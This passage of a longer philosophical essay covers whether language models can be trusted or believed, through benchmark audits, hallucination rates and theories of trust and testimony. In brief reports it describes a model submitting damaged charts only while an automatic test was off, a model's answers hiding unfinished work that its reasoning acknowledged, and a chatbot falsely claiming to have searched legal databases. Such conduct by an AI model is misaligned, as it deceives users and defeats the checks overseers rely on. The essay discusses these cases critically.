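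*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports a similar problem in physics. Experts audited six benchmarks and traced 63 per cent of the error cases they examined to the benchmarks themselves. Models often had a correct solution where the official one was wrong.

These results are strong evidence of skill in reasoning, and recall of the official answers can't explain them, since those answers were wrong. They are weaker evidence of the critical spirit, because a model that works out the right answer without seeing the official one contradicts the expert only by accident. It would show more of the disposition if it read the expert's solution first and objected without being told to look for mistakes.

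The skill also has gaps. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that strong models usually apply the physics correctly but sometimes give a familiar textbook result instead of the one the question calls for. The surgeon riddle led to the same kind of mistake. The physics audit also reports that agents made much less progress on open physics problems than similar agents had made in mathematics. Open problems require more of what the ferry passenger did, working out what needed explaining and which possibilities to consider.

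### Admitting ignorance

Willingness to suspend judgement is on most lists of critical dispositions, and a model can show it by saying that it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, measures this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. It calculates how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, counting only the questions that the model did not answer correctly. In November 2026 it reported a rate of 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The firm's October figures were 50 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

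The difference matters a great deal to a user. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The model with the 59 per cent rate answers about 24 of the other 40 wrongly and declines 16, so 28 per cent of its answers are wrong. The model with the 4 per cent rate answers one or two wrongly and declines the rest, so about 3 per cent of its answers are wrong. Astra is also very strong in science, so a model can evidently be highly skilled without being disposed to decline questions it would get wrong.

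Guessing is sometimes rational, however. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs *c* points. If *p* is the chance that a guess is right, guessing pays when

*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

If a test gives one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong answer or no answer, any guess with a chance of being right is worthwhile. If wrong answers lose one point, a guess is worthwhile only when it is more than 50 per cent likely to be right, and a three-point penalty raises that threshold to 75 per cent. Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most tests don't penalise wrong answers, so developers who aim for high scores end up training models to guess.

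A low rate is also ambiguous. A model that declined every question would get a perfect score of zero, but refusing to judge whatever the evidence is not critical thinking either, so the rate has to be read alongside the number of correct answers. A critical thinker would also guess more freely when a mistake would do little harm. For example, a doctor may guess at a pub quiz but not about a dose. To find out whether a model makes this distinction, researchers could ask it the same questions under different stated penalties for wrong answers and see whether it starts to decline at about the point where guessing would lower its expected score.

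## Trust and reliance: can a machine be trusted at all

A user who knows how often a model guesses can decide how much to rely on its answers. Most philosophers think trusting the model would require more than relying on it.

Suppose a woman is about to rent a shop for her bakery and asks a language model to check the 40-page lease for unusual terms. The model replies that the terms are standard, and she signs without reading the lease or paying a lawyer. A year later the roof leaks, and she learns that a clause on page 31 makes her pay for a new one.

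She certainly relied on the model. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg defines relying on something to do a job as acting on the supposition that it will do it. People rely on bus drivers, microwave ovens and tides. They can also rely on things they doubt, like a hiker who crosses a shaky bridge because it is the only way over the river.

It is less obvious that she trusted the model. Philosophers usually separate trust from reliance by asking which reaction to a failure makes sense. If her alarm clock breaks and she misses a meeting, she will be disappointed, but it makes no sense for her to expect an apology from the clock. If a friend promises to wake her and doesn't bother, she may feel betrayed, blame him and expect an apology.

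People sometimes shout at their printers, but what matters is whether that reaction is fitting. Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, calls something *trust-apt* if one can correctly trust or distrust it. A swindler is trust-apt but untrustworthy. If only people are trust-apt, a printer that often jams is unreliable, but it is neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy.

### What turns reliance into trust

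Annette Baier proposed in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that to trust someone is to rely on her goodwill, and described trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". In her best-known example, Immanuel Kant's neighbours could supposedly tell the time by his daily walk. They relied on him, but he didn't walk for their benefit, so he would not have betrayed them by staying in bed. On this account, the woman with the lease trusted the model only if she expected it to mean well by her.

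Richard Holton objected in 1994 that someone can rely on a person's goodwill without trusting them. A confidence trickster relies on his victim's kindness, but it would be odd to say that he trusts her. Holton thought that trusting someone involves taking a *participant stance* towards them, which includes being ready to feel betrayed if they let you down. This is more than Dennett's intentional stance, which a player can take towards a chess computer without being ready to resent anything it does.

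Karen Jones, in *Trust as an Affective Attitude* (1996), added that besides expecting the person we trust to be competent and to wish us well, we expect her to be moved to act by the thought that we are counting on her. A man who keeps his friend's secret only to avoid getting into trouble doesn't meet this expectation, even though the secret is safe with him.

Katherine Hawley's *Trust, Distrust and Commitment* (2014) gives an account of distrust as well as trust. On her view, to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it. To distrust them is to believe that they have the commitment but not to rely on them to meet it. Neither attitude fits where there is no commitment, which is why most patients neither trust nor distrust their doctor to repair their car. Hawley's definition does not mention motives, so it depends less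 on the trusted party's feelings than Baier's or Jones's does.

C. Thi Nguyen (2022) drops the requirement that the trusted party be an agent. He defines trust as reliance with an *unquestioning attitude*. Someone with this attitude immediately accepts that a thing will do its job and tends to brush aside doubts about it. A climber can trust a rope in this sense, and a walker can trust the ground. The attitude is useful because a person who kept checking everything she depended on would get very little done. Viehoff adds that a violinist whose bow fails during a concert feels something stronger than disappointment, though probably not betrayal.

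These philosophers disagree, and aren't just describing different kinds of trust, because they classify the same cases differently. Nguyen's account implies that Kant's neighbours trusted him if they had stopped wondering whether he would be on time, but Baier used them as an example of people who didn't trust him. Nguyen's account also has trouble explaining cases in which someone seems to trust a person while still monitoring her.

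### Ryan's argument

In 2019 an expert group set up by the European Commission published guidelines for "trustworthy AI", a phrase that covered the technology as well as the people behind it. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, objected that AI is not the kind of thing anyone can trust. His argument has roughly five steps:

1. Someone who trusts, and doesn't merely rely, expects the trusted party to act out of goodwill or because of a commitment to her.
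2. Acting out of goodwill requires feelings, because the trusted party must care about the person who is counting on it.
3. Having such a commitment requires moral responsibility, because others must be able to blame the trusted party if it breaks the commitment.
4. AI has no feelings and is not morally responsible.
5. So nobody can correctly trust AI. People can only rely on it.

Ryan accepts that people can have confidence in an AI system, that it can be competent, and that they can be vulnerable to what it does. These are three of the five elements in his definition of trust. In his view, AI systems lack the other two, which are the possibility of betrayal and the right kind of motive.

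To support the first step, Ryan borrows an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats his female employees well only because he fears the law. The women can rely on him, but if they know his reasons, he can't betray them, because they never credited him with better ones. Some theorists hold a *rational account*, on which trust is a prediction based on past behaviour. That account implies that the women can trust their employer, so Ryan concludes that it describes reliance rather than trust. He also cites the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who pointed out that competent people with the same evidence should agree about how reliable someone is but may differ about whether to trust that person.

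Ryan's argument was about *narrow AI*, systems built for specific or limited tasks. A language model that checks leases, writes programs and solves physics problems hardly fits that description, so his conclusion does not necessarily extend to it. But his reasons would apply to anything that lacks feelings and responsibility, however many tasks it can do.

### Whether trust needs feeling

Ryan argues that AI cannot care about anyone because its emotional reactions are programmed. This describes language models poorly, since their replies result from training and no programmer wrote them. Ryan's conclusion may still hold, though, because a trained reply may involve no more feeling than a programmed one.

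The more important question is what "caring" has to involve. When Jones says that our reliance should move the trusted person, she could mean that the person feels something, or only that knowing about our reliance changes what she does. None of the experiments on effort or motivation shows whether a model feels anything, which is a question of full attribution. But researchers could test the functional question of whether our reliance changes what a model does.

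In *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, Al (2023) argues that trust helps people overcome the vulnerability of depending on others they cannot control, because those others may respond to being trusted. Al grants that animals and institutions could also respond, so trust need not be confined to people. But narrow AI cannot respond to trust, so trust loses its function between people and machines. Al concludes that we should direct our trust to those who can respond to it and whom we can hold responsible. Some users may sincerely feel trust in AI, but on this account the feeling can't help them overcome their vulnerability.

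The claim that AI is unresponsive to trust is weaker for language models than for older systems. A model's output depends on everything in its input, including a statement that someone is counting on it. Urging models to take care improved their writing in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, but the models may just have been following an instruction. A better test would ask models to find the bad clauses in the same lease, with one of two notes attached. One note would say that the tenant will decide whether to sign based on this review alone, and the other that a lawyer will check every clause afterwards. Neither would ask for extra care. A model that responded to trust would find more of the bad clauses when no lawyer was going to check.

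The limited evidence suggests otherwise. In one unusual run, DeepSeek v4 Pro submitted damaged charts only while the automatic test was off, which is when the company depended on the model most. A person who behaved this way would be responding to inspection, not to trust.

If a later model passed the test, Al would have to give up the claim that AI cannot respond to trust, at least in the functional sense. Even if every model failed, Nguyen could reply that trust has a broader function, which is to let us make people and things part of our own agency, as a driver does with a map on her phone. Trust in machines can plainly serve that function. Al's argument therefore depends on a fact about AI and on a choice about which function of trust matters most.

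### Whether trust needs someone to blame

Ryan's argument about responsibility mostly concerns companies. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that nobody controls a learning machine well enough to be fairly held responsible for what it does. Ryan replies that a manufacturer can't avoid responsibility for a crash by saying the car made its own decisions. He fears that calling AI trustworthy would give companies this excuse.

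This is a good reason to keep holding companies responsible, but a weaker reason to think that a machine could never be responsible as well, since an employee and her employer can share the blame for one mistake. Blaming a current model would probably achieve little, though, because the blame would not carry over to its next conversation.

Nickel (2022), in *Trust in medical artificial intelligence*, agrees that AI bears no moral obligations but argues that we can trust it anyway. He describes a clinician who used to judge for herself whether a fragile patient should have some treatment, and who now mostly goes by a colour-coded risk score. She has given the system *discretionary authority*, the power to settle a question that no rule settles in advance. This counts as trust if she does it because she predicts that the system will perform well and because performing well is its function.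 We can think that a device should do its job, as well as predict that it will, without supposing that it has motives. The people who built and supplied the system have a moral obligation to the clinician to make sure that it works, because they invited her to hand over some of her judgement.

The obvious objection is that the woman with the lease is then trusting the people behind the model. Viehoff argues that someone who feels betrayed by the engineer who designed her phone had trusted the engineer. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, also find it unclear where the trust lies on Nickel's account. Nickel deliberately leaves open whether trust in AI reduces to trust in the people behind it. He compares it to trusting whoever delivers the parcels to one's building, without knowing whether that is one person or several. But he notes that good developers can produce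 a bad system, so judging the system is not the same as judging them. The woman could believe that a company was honest and competent and still doubt its model's answers about property law. She must therefore assess the model separately, which Ryan could accept while calling the result reliance.

Nickel's account also yields four questions that are useful whatever we call the relationship. Which question does the user let the system answer? Are there good reasons to let it? Does she have access to those reasons? Has she limited the system's authority properly? The woman let the model decide which terms were unusual, and she probably didn't know how often it misses one. She signed at once, so she also let its answer settle whether the lease was worth having, which she had never asked.

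Others place the obligation in the machine itself. Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, propose that an AI system is trustworthy if it meets obligations that come from its function. Choi's *The Trustworthiness of AI* states the view more exactly: a system is trustworthy with regard to a task if and only if it has an obligation to do the task and a strong enough disposition to do it. It has the obligation if the task is its design function, which is what its makers built it to do, or its *etiological function*, which is the effect that explains why such things exist. Hearts exist because pumping blood helped our ancestors survive, so a heart ought to pump blood. A heart that stops is failing to do what it ought to do, but nobody blames it. If obligations of this sort are enough for trustworthiness, Ryan is wrong to require something that we can blame.

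The account is harder to apply to a language model than to a heart or a cancer scanner. Developers build general-purpose models to do almost anything users ask, so it is debatable whether checking leases is part of the design function. The etiological function may be a bigger problem. Training preserved the behaviour that graders scored highly, so if graders rewarded reviews that looked thorough, the function of the behaviour may be to look thorough. A confident review that missed the clause about the roof could then still fulfil its etiological function. Anyone who applies this account to language models has to explain which function creates the obligation when the design and etiological functions conflict.

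In *Network of AI and trustworthy*, Song (2023) responds to Simion and Kelp by arguing that trustworthy AI needs both reliable technology and trustworthy people. Ryan could accept nearly all of this, because he never denied that we can trust the companies and individuals behind AI.

### Reliance without checking

One can also reject Ryan's first step and define trust without goodwill or commitment. *In AI We Trust Incrementally* (Ferrario, Loi and Viganò, 2020) does this in layers. *Simple trust* is a willingness to rely on something without monitoring it or gathering more information about what it can do. *Reflective trust* is the belief that it is trustworthy. *Paradigmatic trust* combines the two.

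A person can have one layer of trust without the other. A bank clerk who believes the note-counting machine is trustworthy, but has to recount every bundle because of the bank's rules, has reflective trust without simple trust. The woman who signed the lease without reading it had simple trust in the model. If she also believed that the model deserved that trust, she had the paradigmatic kind.

Durán and Pozzi ask why reliance should need constant monitoring and become something else when the monitoring stops, since people rely on a lamp for years without checking it. Ferrario and colleagues can answer that this unchecked reliance is what they mean by trusting the lamp, and the difference between checking and not checking is real. But simple trust doesn't make it appropriate to blame the trusted party, as Ryan wants trust to do. Nickel observes that if a clinician trusts a system in this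 sense and things go badly, she has only herself to blame.

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who had served on the European expert group, called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense". In *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) agree that a machine has no goodwill or moral obligations. But they reject both sides' starting point and argue that trust in AI is a separate notion from trust in people, although the two share a core. Both require reliability and something beyond it, and both help someone who is vulnerable and can't be certain of the outcome. The further element concerns motives or obligations when the trust is between people, while for AI it includes fairness, transparency and respect for human autonomy.

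Software that detects skin cancer can match or outperform doctors in tests, yet some of these programs have done significantly worse on dark skin. A hospital therefore needs to know more than the software's average accuracy. It also needs to know who is responsible for a wrong diagnosis that nobody can explain.

The example makes a good case for ethical standards but a weaker one for calling them standards of trust. A passenger lift should also be reliable and accessible to people in wheelchairs, whose safety depends on it. If that is enough for trust, the shared core has little to do with what we want from a friend. Zanotti and colleagues concede that one could use a word other than "trustworthy" for AI. They defend the term partly on the grounds that regulators need a notion that covers more than performance, and that the European guidelines already use this one.

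### Which concept to use

Viehoff addresses that question of choice. Philosophers who practise *conceptual engineering* ask which concept it would be best to have, as well as which one our words already express. Astronomers did something similar in 2006, when they adopted a definition of "planet" because it fitted their theories of how planets form, which meant Pluto no longer counted as one.

Viehoff compares a narrow concept of trust, which covers only fairly advanced agents, with a broad one that also covers machines. A good concept should distinguish trust from reliance, explain why trust can be rational and how it supports cooperation, account for the emotions that follow a breach of trust, and make sense of distrust. He finds that neither concept clearly does better, as long as everyone knows which one they are using.

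Our emotions when trust is broken may favour the narrow concept of trust less than they seem to. Only agents can betray us, but Viehoff points out that betrayal is often too strong a word even between people. A lecturer whose student misses an online appointment is slightly annoyed, although she trusted him to come. Viehoff suggests that all breaches of trust have an unexpected reversal in common, and machines can surprise us as much as people can.

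Surprise alone seems too weak to separate the two cases, because a lamp that suddenly goes out is surprising too. The lecturer also has a complaint against her student, who owed her at least a message, but she would have none against a lamp. Even mild blame therefore separates the cases better than betrayal or surprise does. A defender of the broad concept can accept this and conclude that blame applies only to the trust we place in people.

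People don't all use the same concept of trust, and this worries Ryan and Al. A user may call a chatbot trustworthy because it is usually right, and then come to think that it cares about her or shares the blame with its maker. Viehoff doubts that this confusion is common. He cites a finding that people willing to judge AI in terms of trust are no more likely to hold it fully morally responsible.

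Viehoff also sees a drawback in the narrow concept that its supporters overlook. If AI is not trust-apt, people cannot distrust it either. They can only decline to rely on it, which sounds much milder. He thinks that being able to express distrust of technology that large companies press on people may matter more than avoiding misplaced trust. Designers might respond to such distrust by improving their products. A supporter of the narrow concept could answer that people can still distrust the companies, and that the companies are the ones that need to be pressured. Viehoff reaches no verdict, but he sees some reason to favour an intermediate account like Nickel's, which extends trust to machines and keeps the moral expectations.

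### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Durán and Pozzi's survey describes two camps with rather absolute, directly opposed positions. In *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Ferrario (2025) finds it "somewhat disheartening" that the discussion continues. He proposes treating reliance as basic and trust as a property of reliance that comes in degrees. On this view, people trust more when they rely on something with less monitoring or more confidence.

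His example is Bob, a lung specialist who uses an AI system to read X-rays. Bob's reliance is *appropriate* if he follows the system when it is right and his own judgement when it is wrong. He relies on it as appropriately as his colleagues do, but he trusts it less. He studies its documentation, interrupts other doctors to ask for second opinions, and has an engineer build him a special interface.

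The proposal gives researchers something to measure, which would be useful because systematic reviews have found no consistent body of evidence about how people come to trust AI. Ferrario thinks clearer theory would help. The drawback is that, under the proposal, anyone who relies on something trusts it at least a little. The hiker has some trust in the shaky bridge, and the women trust Potter's sexist employer a good deal if they have stopped watching him. Ferrario expects that some scholars will always reject an account of this kind.

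Tacca, a philosopher at the University of Tasmania, describes a similar stalemate. Accounts that reserve trust for agents preserve its ethical features but misrepresent how people engage with AI. Accounts that allow trust in AI fit ordinary speech and current policy better, but critics say they overlook those ethical features. Tacca calls the choice between trust and mere reliance "a central open problem". The two positions have hardly changed since Ryan wrote in 2020, even though AI systems have changed enormously, which suggests that much of the disagreement is not about the systems themselves.

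### The lease under each account

Each account leads to a different conclusion about the woman who signed the lease. Some of these conclusions are about whether she trusted the model, and others are about whether the model was trustworthy.

| What trust or trustworthiness requires | Verdict on the model that checked the lease | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Goodwill | She could correctly trust it only if it wished her well | Whether some state in the model favours her interests, and whether goodwill must be felt |
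| Readiness to feel betrayed | She trusted it if she was ready to feel this, but perhaps not correctly | Her attitude, and whether a model can deserve resentment |
| Being moved by her reliance | She could correctly trust it only if her reliance affected its work | The result of an experiment, and whether being moved must be felt |
| Commitment | She could correctly trust it only if it had a commitment to check the lease | What counts as a commitment |
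| Unquestioning attitude | She trusted it | How she relied on it |
| Simple trust | She trusted it | Whether she was willing to rely on it without monitoring |
| Discretionary authority | She trusted it if she thought that finding such terms was its job | Her expectations, and what the developer had invited her to expect |
| Obligations from function | It was trustworthy if checking leases was its function and it was disposed to do this well | What it is for, and how often it misses a clause |
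| Reliability with fairness and transparency | It was trustworthy if it met these standards | How it performs for different users and leases, and how open its workings are |
| Trust as a degree of reliance | She trusted it a great deal | How little she checked, and how confident she was |

Nguyen and Ryan disagree about what "trust" should mean, and they would still disagree if they accepted all the same facts about the model. Suppose everyone agreed that the model feels nothing, that nobody can sensibly blame it and that it misses one bad clause in fifty. Nguyen's account would still imply that the woman trusted it, and Ryan's that she only relied on it.

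Some other verdicts would change with the evidence. If models reviewed leases more carefully when nobody else was going to check, they could meet Jones's requirement, at least in its functional form. If the model missed half of all bad clauses, it would hardly be trustworthy on Simion and Kelp's account. Nguyen's verdict would stay the same, because a climber can take an unquestioning attitude towards a rotten rope.

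Commitment raises both sorts of question. Suppose the model had written that it would check every clause. Even a character that lasts for only one conversation could keep that promise, because it would finish checking before the conversation ended. Researchers might find out whether anything in the model worked like an intention to keep the promise, but no experiment could settle whether such an intention is enough for a commitment or whether there must also be someone who will answer for breaking it.

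Whether we call the woman's attitude trust or reliance makes little difference to who is to blame. Ryan would deny that she trusted the model and Nickel might say that she did, but both would blame the company if it had advertised the model as reliable for checking leases. If it had not, more of the blame would shift to her. A lawyer friend who skimmed the lease and gave her the same answer would himself be accountable for it.

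## Testimony: may one take a model's word

If the lawyer friend had told the woman that her lease was standard, his word would have been her reason to believe it. Philosophers call this kind of source *testimony*, and almost everyone relies on it to know their own date of birth. They disagree about when a hearer may believe what someone says. This dispute is narrower than the one about trust, because someone could reasonably believe a model's answer while holding that no machine could betray them.

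### Three norms for believing people

DuVall (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, compares two people who report that the main road is closed. One is an honest friend who is usually right about such things. The other is a new neighbour about whom the hearer knows nothing. Most philosophers would say the hearer may believe the friend, so the dispute is mainly about whether she may believe the neighbour.

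Some hold that people have a *default entitlement* to believe what others tell them unless they have grounds for doubt. Tyler Burge defended this view in 1993 by arguing that an intelligible statement indicates a rational source, and that we may presume that what a rational source says is true.

Reductionists, who usually trace their view to David Hume, demand positive evidence that the speaker is reliable, so they would not have the hearer believe the neighbour yet. Elizabeth Fricker says hearers should ask what best explains a statement. If a friend reports seeing flying saucers, she might be joking, mistaken or right. The hearer should believe her only if the best explanation is that she is sincere and competent.

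On the *assurance view*, which Richard Moran and others defend, a speaker who tells someone something vouches for its truth, and this gives the hearer a reason to believe it that isn't just another piece of evidence. A thermometer gives evidence of the temperature without vouching for it. Álvarez and Espinosa (2024), in *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios*, worry that this view leaves hearers exposed to deceit. They draw instead on Paul Faulkner's account, in which the hearer expects the speaker to be honest because the hearer is depending on them. This expectation is reasonable partly because people who lie lose their reputation.

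### What each norm needs from the speaker

Burge's argument depends on a link between making sense and being rational. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues argue in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models* that chatbots break this link, because their invented answers are as intelligible as their correct ones. Even if a model that can solve research problems in physics is in some sense a rational source, intelligibility wouldn't help a reader tell its guesses from its other answers. The entitlement also lapses when a hearer has grounds for doubt. Anyone who knows that models sometimes invent facts has such grounds, so, oddly, only readers who don't know this can keep the entitlement.

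A good record may be enough to meet the demand for positive evidence, even if the system has no mind. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that a system need not understand truth to produce justified outputs, as long as it reliably tracks it. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, grants that models transmit information reliably but fears that people who rely on them will stop trying to understand why anything is true. That worry is a good reason for a student to work through a proof herself, but a weaker reason not to believe a model about a train time.

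Fricker also asks for sincerity, which is harder to find in a model. As Álvarez and Espinosa recount, Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that a machine cannot be insincere, because a mismatch between its output and its inner state would only be a breakdown. His argument looks weaker now that acknowledgments of unfinished work have appeared far more often in the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B than in its answers. To call this insincerity in the functional sense, researchers would need to show that the model represented the work as unfinished and that this representation helped produce the misleading answer.

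The assurance view requires a speaker who can answer for the claim. Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn hold that a speaker can assert something only if others can penalise the speaker for being wrong. Listeners must track the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this tracking, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. They think a model could meet the first two conditions but not the last. Training can give false answers a lower score, but a lower score may change a model without being bad *for* it, just as a length penalty may shorten a model's reasoning without making the reasoning a burden.

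The company could vouch for the model's answers instead, and it has a reputation to lose. But chatbot makers usually display a notice that answers may be wrong, and displaying it is close to refusing to vouch for any particular answer.

In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory suggests that people who treat a chatbot's output as meaningful engage in a kind of make-believe. This might explain why a reader feels that the chatbot has given its word, but it doesn't settle whether she should believe the answer. Mallory does allow that it may sometimes be more rational to trust a bot than a person.

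### Magnus on judging a stranger's claims

In earlier work on Wikipedia, the philosopher P. D. Magnus listed ways people judge claims by strangers online. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus goes through five of them and argues that none readily works for a chatbot.

**Authority.** People believe an established source and discount a shady one. Magnus argues that a chatbot can't be an authority because it represents how people talk, not the world they talk about. He cites two lawyers who were fined in 2023 for submitting court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When one of them asked whether the cases were real, ChatGPT replied that it had checked legal databases, which it had no means of doing.

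Magnus says that real citation involves consulting sources, with ordinary database searches if necessary. Many chatbots can now do this, so his objection applies mainly to models working without tools. A reader can still make the lawyer's mistake, because a model's statement that it searched a database doesn't prove that it did. The reader needs the search record or the source itself.

Someone who writes like a physicist has probably learned some physics along the way. A language model can pick up the style from text without getting the physics right, so the style is no longer much evidence of knowledge. Better models still have this problem, because the mistakes they do make are just as well written.

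**Plausibility of content.** A reader can reject an obviously absurd claim. Magnus got an answer from ChatGPT that the "James-Rudner-Douglas thesis" was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, which the name itself shows is wrong. But he thinks an answer's plausibility is no reason to believe it, because a chatbot does not distinguish assertion from conjecture. This is too sweeping for current models, some of which decline to answer most of the questions they would get wrong.

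People test a source on what they already know, then believe it about the rest. This works with a human expert because her knowledge is unlikely to end exactly where theirs does. ChatGPT answered Magnus's questions about a widely discussed argument quite well, then gave terrible answers about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, a related idea that appears under that name in only a handful of papers. When he asked about the thesis at the start of a conversation, it replied that it had no information, so the earlier correct answers had apparently made a false one more likely.

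Benchmarks are calibration on a large scale, and they have the same weakness. GPT-6 Astra's 49 correct answers to 50 physics problems are good evidence about a 51st problem of the same kind, but poor evidence about an obscure philosophical label. Magnus adds that developers keep changing their models, so a benchmark score can go out of date without the user noticing.

People consult several sources and believe what the sources agree on. How much this helps depends on whether the sources make the same mistakes. Suppose two sources are each right 80 per cent of the time, and each picks one of the same ten wrong answers at random when it errs. If they err independently, an answer they agree on is more than 99 per cent likely to be right. If they always make the same mistakes, that figure stays at 80 per cent. Asking one chatbot twice, or asking two that learned from much the same text, may be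 closer to the second case.

Magnus asks why anyone who is going to consult traditional sources would bother with the chatbot. One answer is that checking a source is often much quicker than finding it. Magnus claims that nobody should trust a chatbot without a reason they can explain clearly, but he doesn't claim to have proved that chatbots can never be trusted. A user has such a reason if she can say that the chatbot does well on questions like hers and that she opened the page it cited.

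### Why fluent answers get too much credit

Few readers go through Magnus's list before believing an answer. Heersmink and colleagues think that the experience of using a chatbot discourages them from doing so. A practised user stops noticing the chat window, as a practised carpenter stops noticing the hammer. The answers are also easy to understand, and the chatbot calls itself "I". The training data and the computation behind any particular answer remain hidden, so a reader who does stop to check has little to inspect.

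In March 2023, ChatGPT told a user that Leonardo da Vinci painted the *Mona Lisa* in 1815, almost three centuries after his death. Someone who knew roughly when Leonardo lived would have noticed the error, but to anyone else the sentence would have looked just like a correct one.

Heersmink and colleagues argue that fluency causes problems under both of the older norms. It triggers the default entitlement, and people who want positive evidence may mistake a confident, articulate manner for it. The second point is an objection only to how people apply the norm, because a confident manner is not good evidence of reliability. Heersmink and colleagues also rely mostly on descriptions of what it is like to use a chatbot, and they did not measure how much fluency changes what readers believe.

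They recommend that chatbots link to their sources and show how confident they are in an answer, though they concede that this will make conversation less smooth. A confidence figure helps only if it is accurate, meaning that about nine in ten answers marked "90 per cent" are right.

### New categories for machine output

Whether a model's output counts as testimony at all is a separate question. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, identifies three premises behind the usual answer that it does not:

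1. A testifier must intend to convey something.
2. Others must be able to assess a testifier as a rational and responsible thinker.
3. A testifier must be something that people can trust, as opposed to merely relying on it.

On this view, conversational AI fails all three. The premise about intention has exceptions even among people. Sylvia Plath presumably didn't write her diaries to inform the public, but readers learn about her life from them. Jennifer Lackey therefore counts a statement as testimony if an audience can reasonably take it as conveying information, whatever its author intended. She still holds that only persons can testify.

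Freiman accepts that machines lack these human features and proposes a separate category, *AI-testimony*. To qualify, an output must state or imply a proposition, and an AI must generate the output with no human directly involved in producing or delivering it. Receiving it must also feel similar to being told something by a person. A recorded station announcement is therefore not AI-testimony, and neither is a text message from Freiman's brother that a phone reads aloud. Responsibility stays with the people and institutions behind the system.

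Under his formal definition, the proposition must also be true, and a person who receives it this way gains knowledge. Taken literally, this is too broad. If a model made up a date that happened to be right, the case would meet every condition, but a reader who believed the date would only have been lucky. The category identifies where a belief came from, but doesn't help a reader decide whether to hold it.

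Freiman and Boaz Miller had earlier proposed *quasi-testimony*. A machine's output qualifies if its makers designed it to resemble testimony and it conforms to a norm borrowed from, or close to, the norms for human testimony. When an airport loudspeaker announces that a flight is boarding, passengers think the announcement *ought* to be true, as they would if a member of staff had told them, rather than just predicting that it is.

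Álvarez and Espinosa reply that we can trace the announcement to people who decided on it, whereas nobody chose the particular sentences a language model produces. They conclude that the resemblance to testimony is superficial. But a company can set a norm for sentences that nobody chose. It could promise, for example, that every passage in quotation marks appears word for word in the cited source, and have ordinary software check this before the user sees the answer. Readers could then hold the output to that norm and complain to the company if it fell short.

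Philosophers are still proposing such categories. Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, responds to Freiman by defending "technological testimony". Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, thinks that replacing or revising human-centred concepts does little to answer the questions that matter, such as which of two AI systems to believe. New definitions can also misclassify cases. Suppose a student generates several essays with language models and hands in the best one. Her professor realises this but still learns something about Soviet media from the essay. This looks like a clear case of AI-testimony, but Freiman's definition may exclude it because a human selected the text.

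Bell instead proposes keeping the familiar concepts and treating an AI *as if* it were a human testifier, as scientists study one system by using another as a model of it. A conclusion about people carries over to the AI only if the features that support it in people have counterparts in the AI, and if no known difference between the two undermines it. Bell gives the example of an argument by the philosopher Amber Ross. Patients may defer to a doctor whose reasoning they cannot follow, and Ross argues that an AI system's opacity need not rule out deference either, provided that further conditions hold.

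The method is useful partly because it shows where the comparison fails. Bell lists sincerity among the human features that AI systems lack, so nothing that depends on a speaker's sincerity carries over to them. He is less cautious about how people choose between rival experts, which they do by looking at track records, biases and whether other experts agree. Bell thinks the differences between humans and AI don't affect this. But agreement is persuasive only to the extent that the experts don't all make the same mistakes, and Magnus doubted sampling because chatbots might. Bell's method would let him adjust the comparison by imagining human experts who had all learned from one textbook.

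### Whether the output is "bullshit"

One argument, if correct, would make a model's word worthless even when it is true. It begins with the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit*, which distinguishes a liar, who pays attention to the truth in order to hide it, from a bullshitter, who doesn't care whether what he says is true. In a passage that Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* reproduces, Frankfurt writes that the bullshitter necessarily tries to deceive us about "his enterprise", meaning what he is up to. A job applicant who praises a company's history without having read about it may get everything right and still be bullshitting.

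Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, apply this to language models:

1. Speech or text that someone or something produces without concern for its truth is bullshit.
2. Language models produce text that looks true, but they cannot be concerned with whether it is.
3. So their output is bullshit, including the parts that are true.

They distinguish *soft* bullshit, which requires only a lack of concern for truth, from *hard* bullshit, which also requires an attempt to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims. They hold that models clearly produce at least one kind. The soft kind is the safer charge, because the hard kind requires an intention to mislead, and they repeat in their *Correction* (2024) that they are not confident that chatbots have any intentions.

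*When the Wrong AI Gets Called “Bullshit”* objects that calling a model's output bullshit is a category error, because Frankfurt was writing about thinkers who could have cared about the truth and didn't. A thermometer doesn't care about the truth either, and nobody calls its readings bullshit. Hicks and colleagues could answer that nobody designed thermometers to sound convincing. This is fair, but it moves the complaint from the model to its designers, who can care about the truth.

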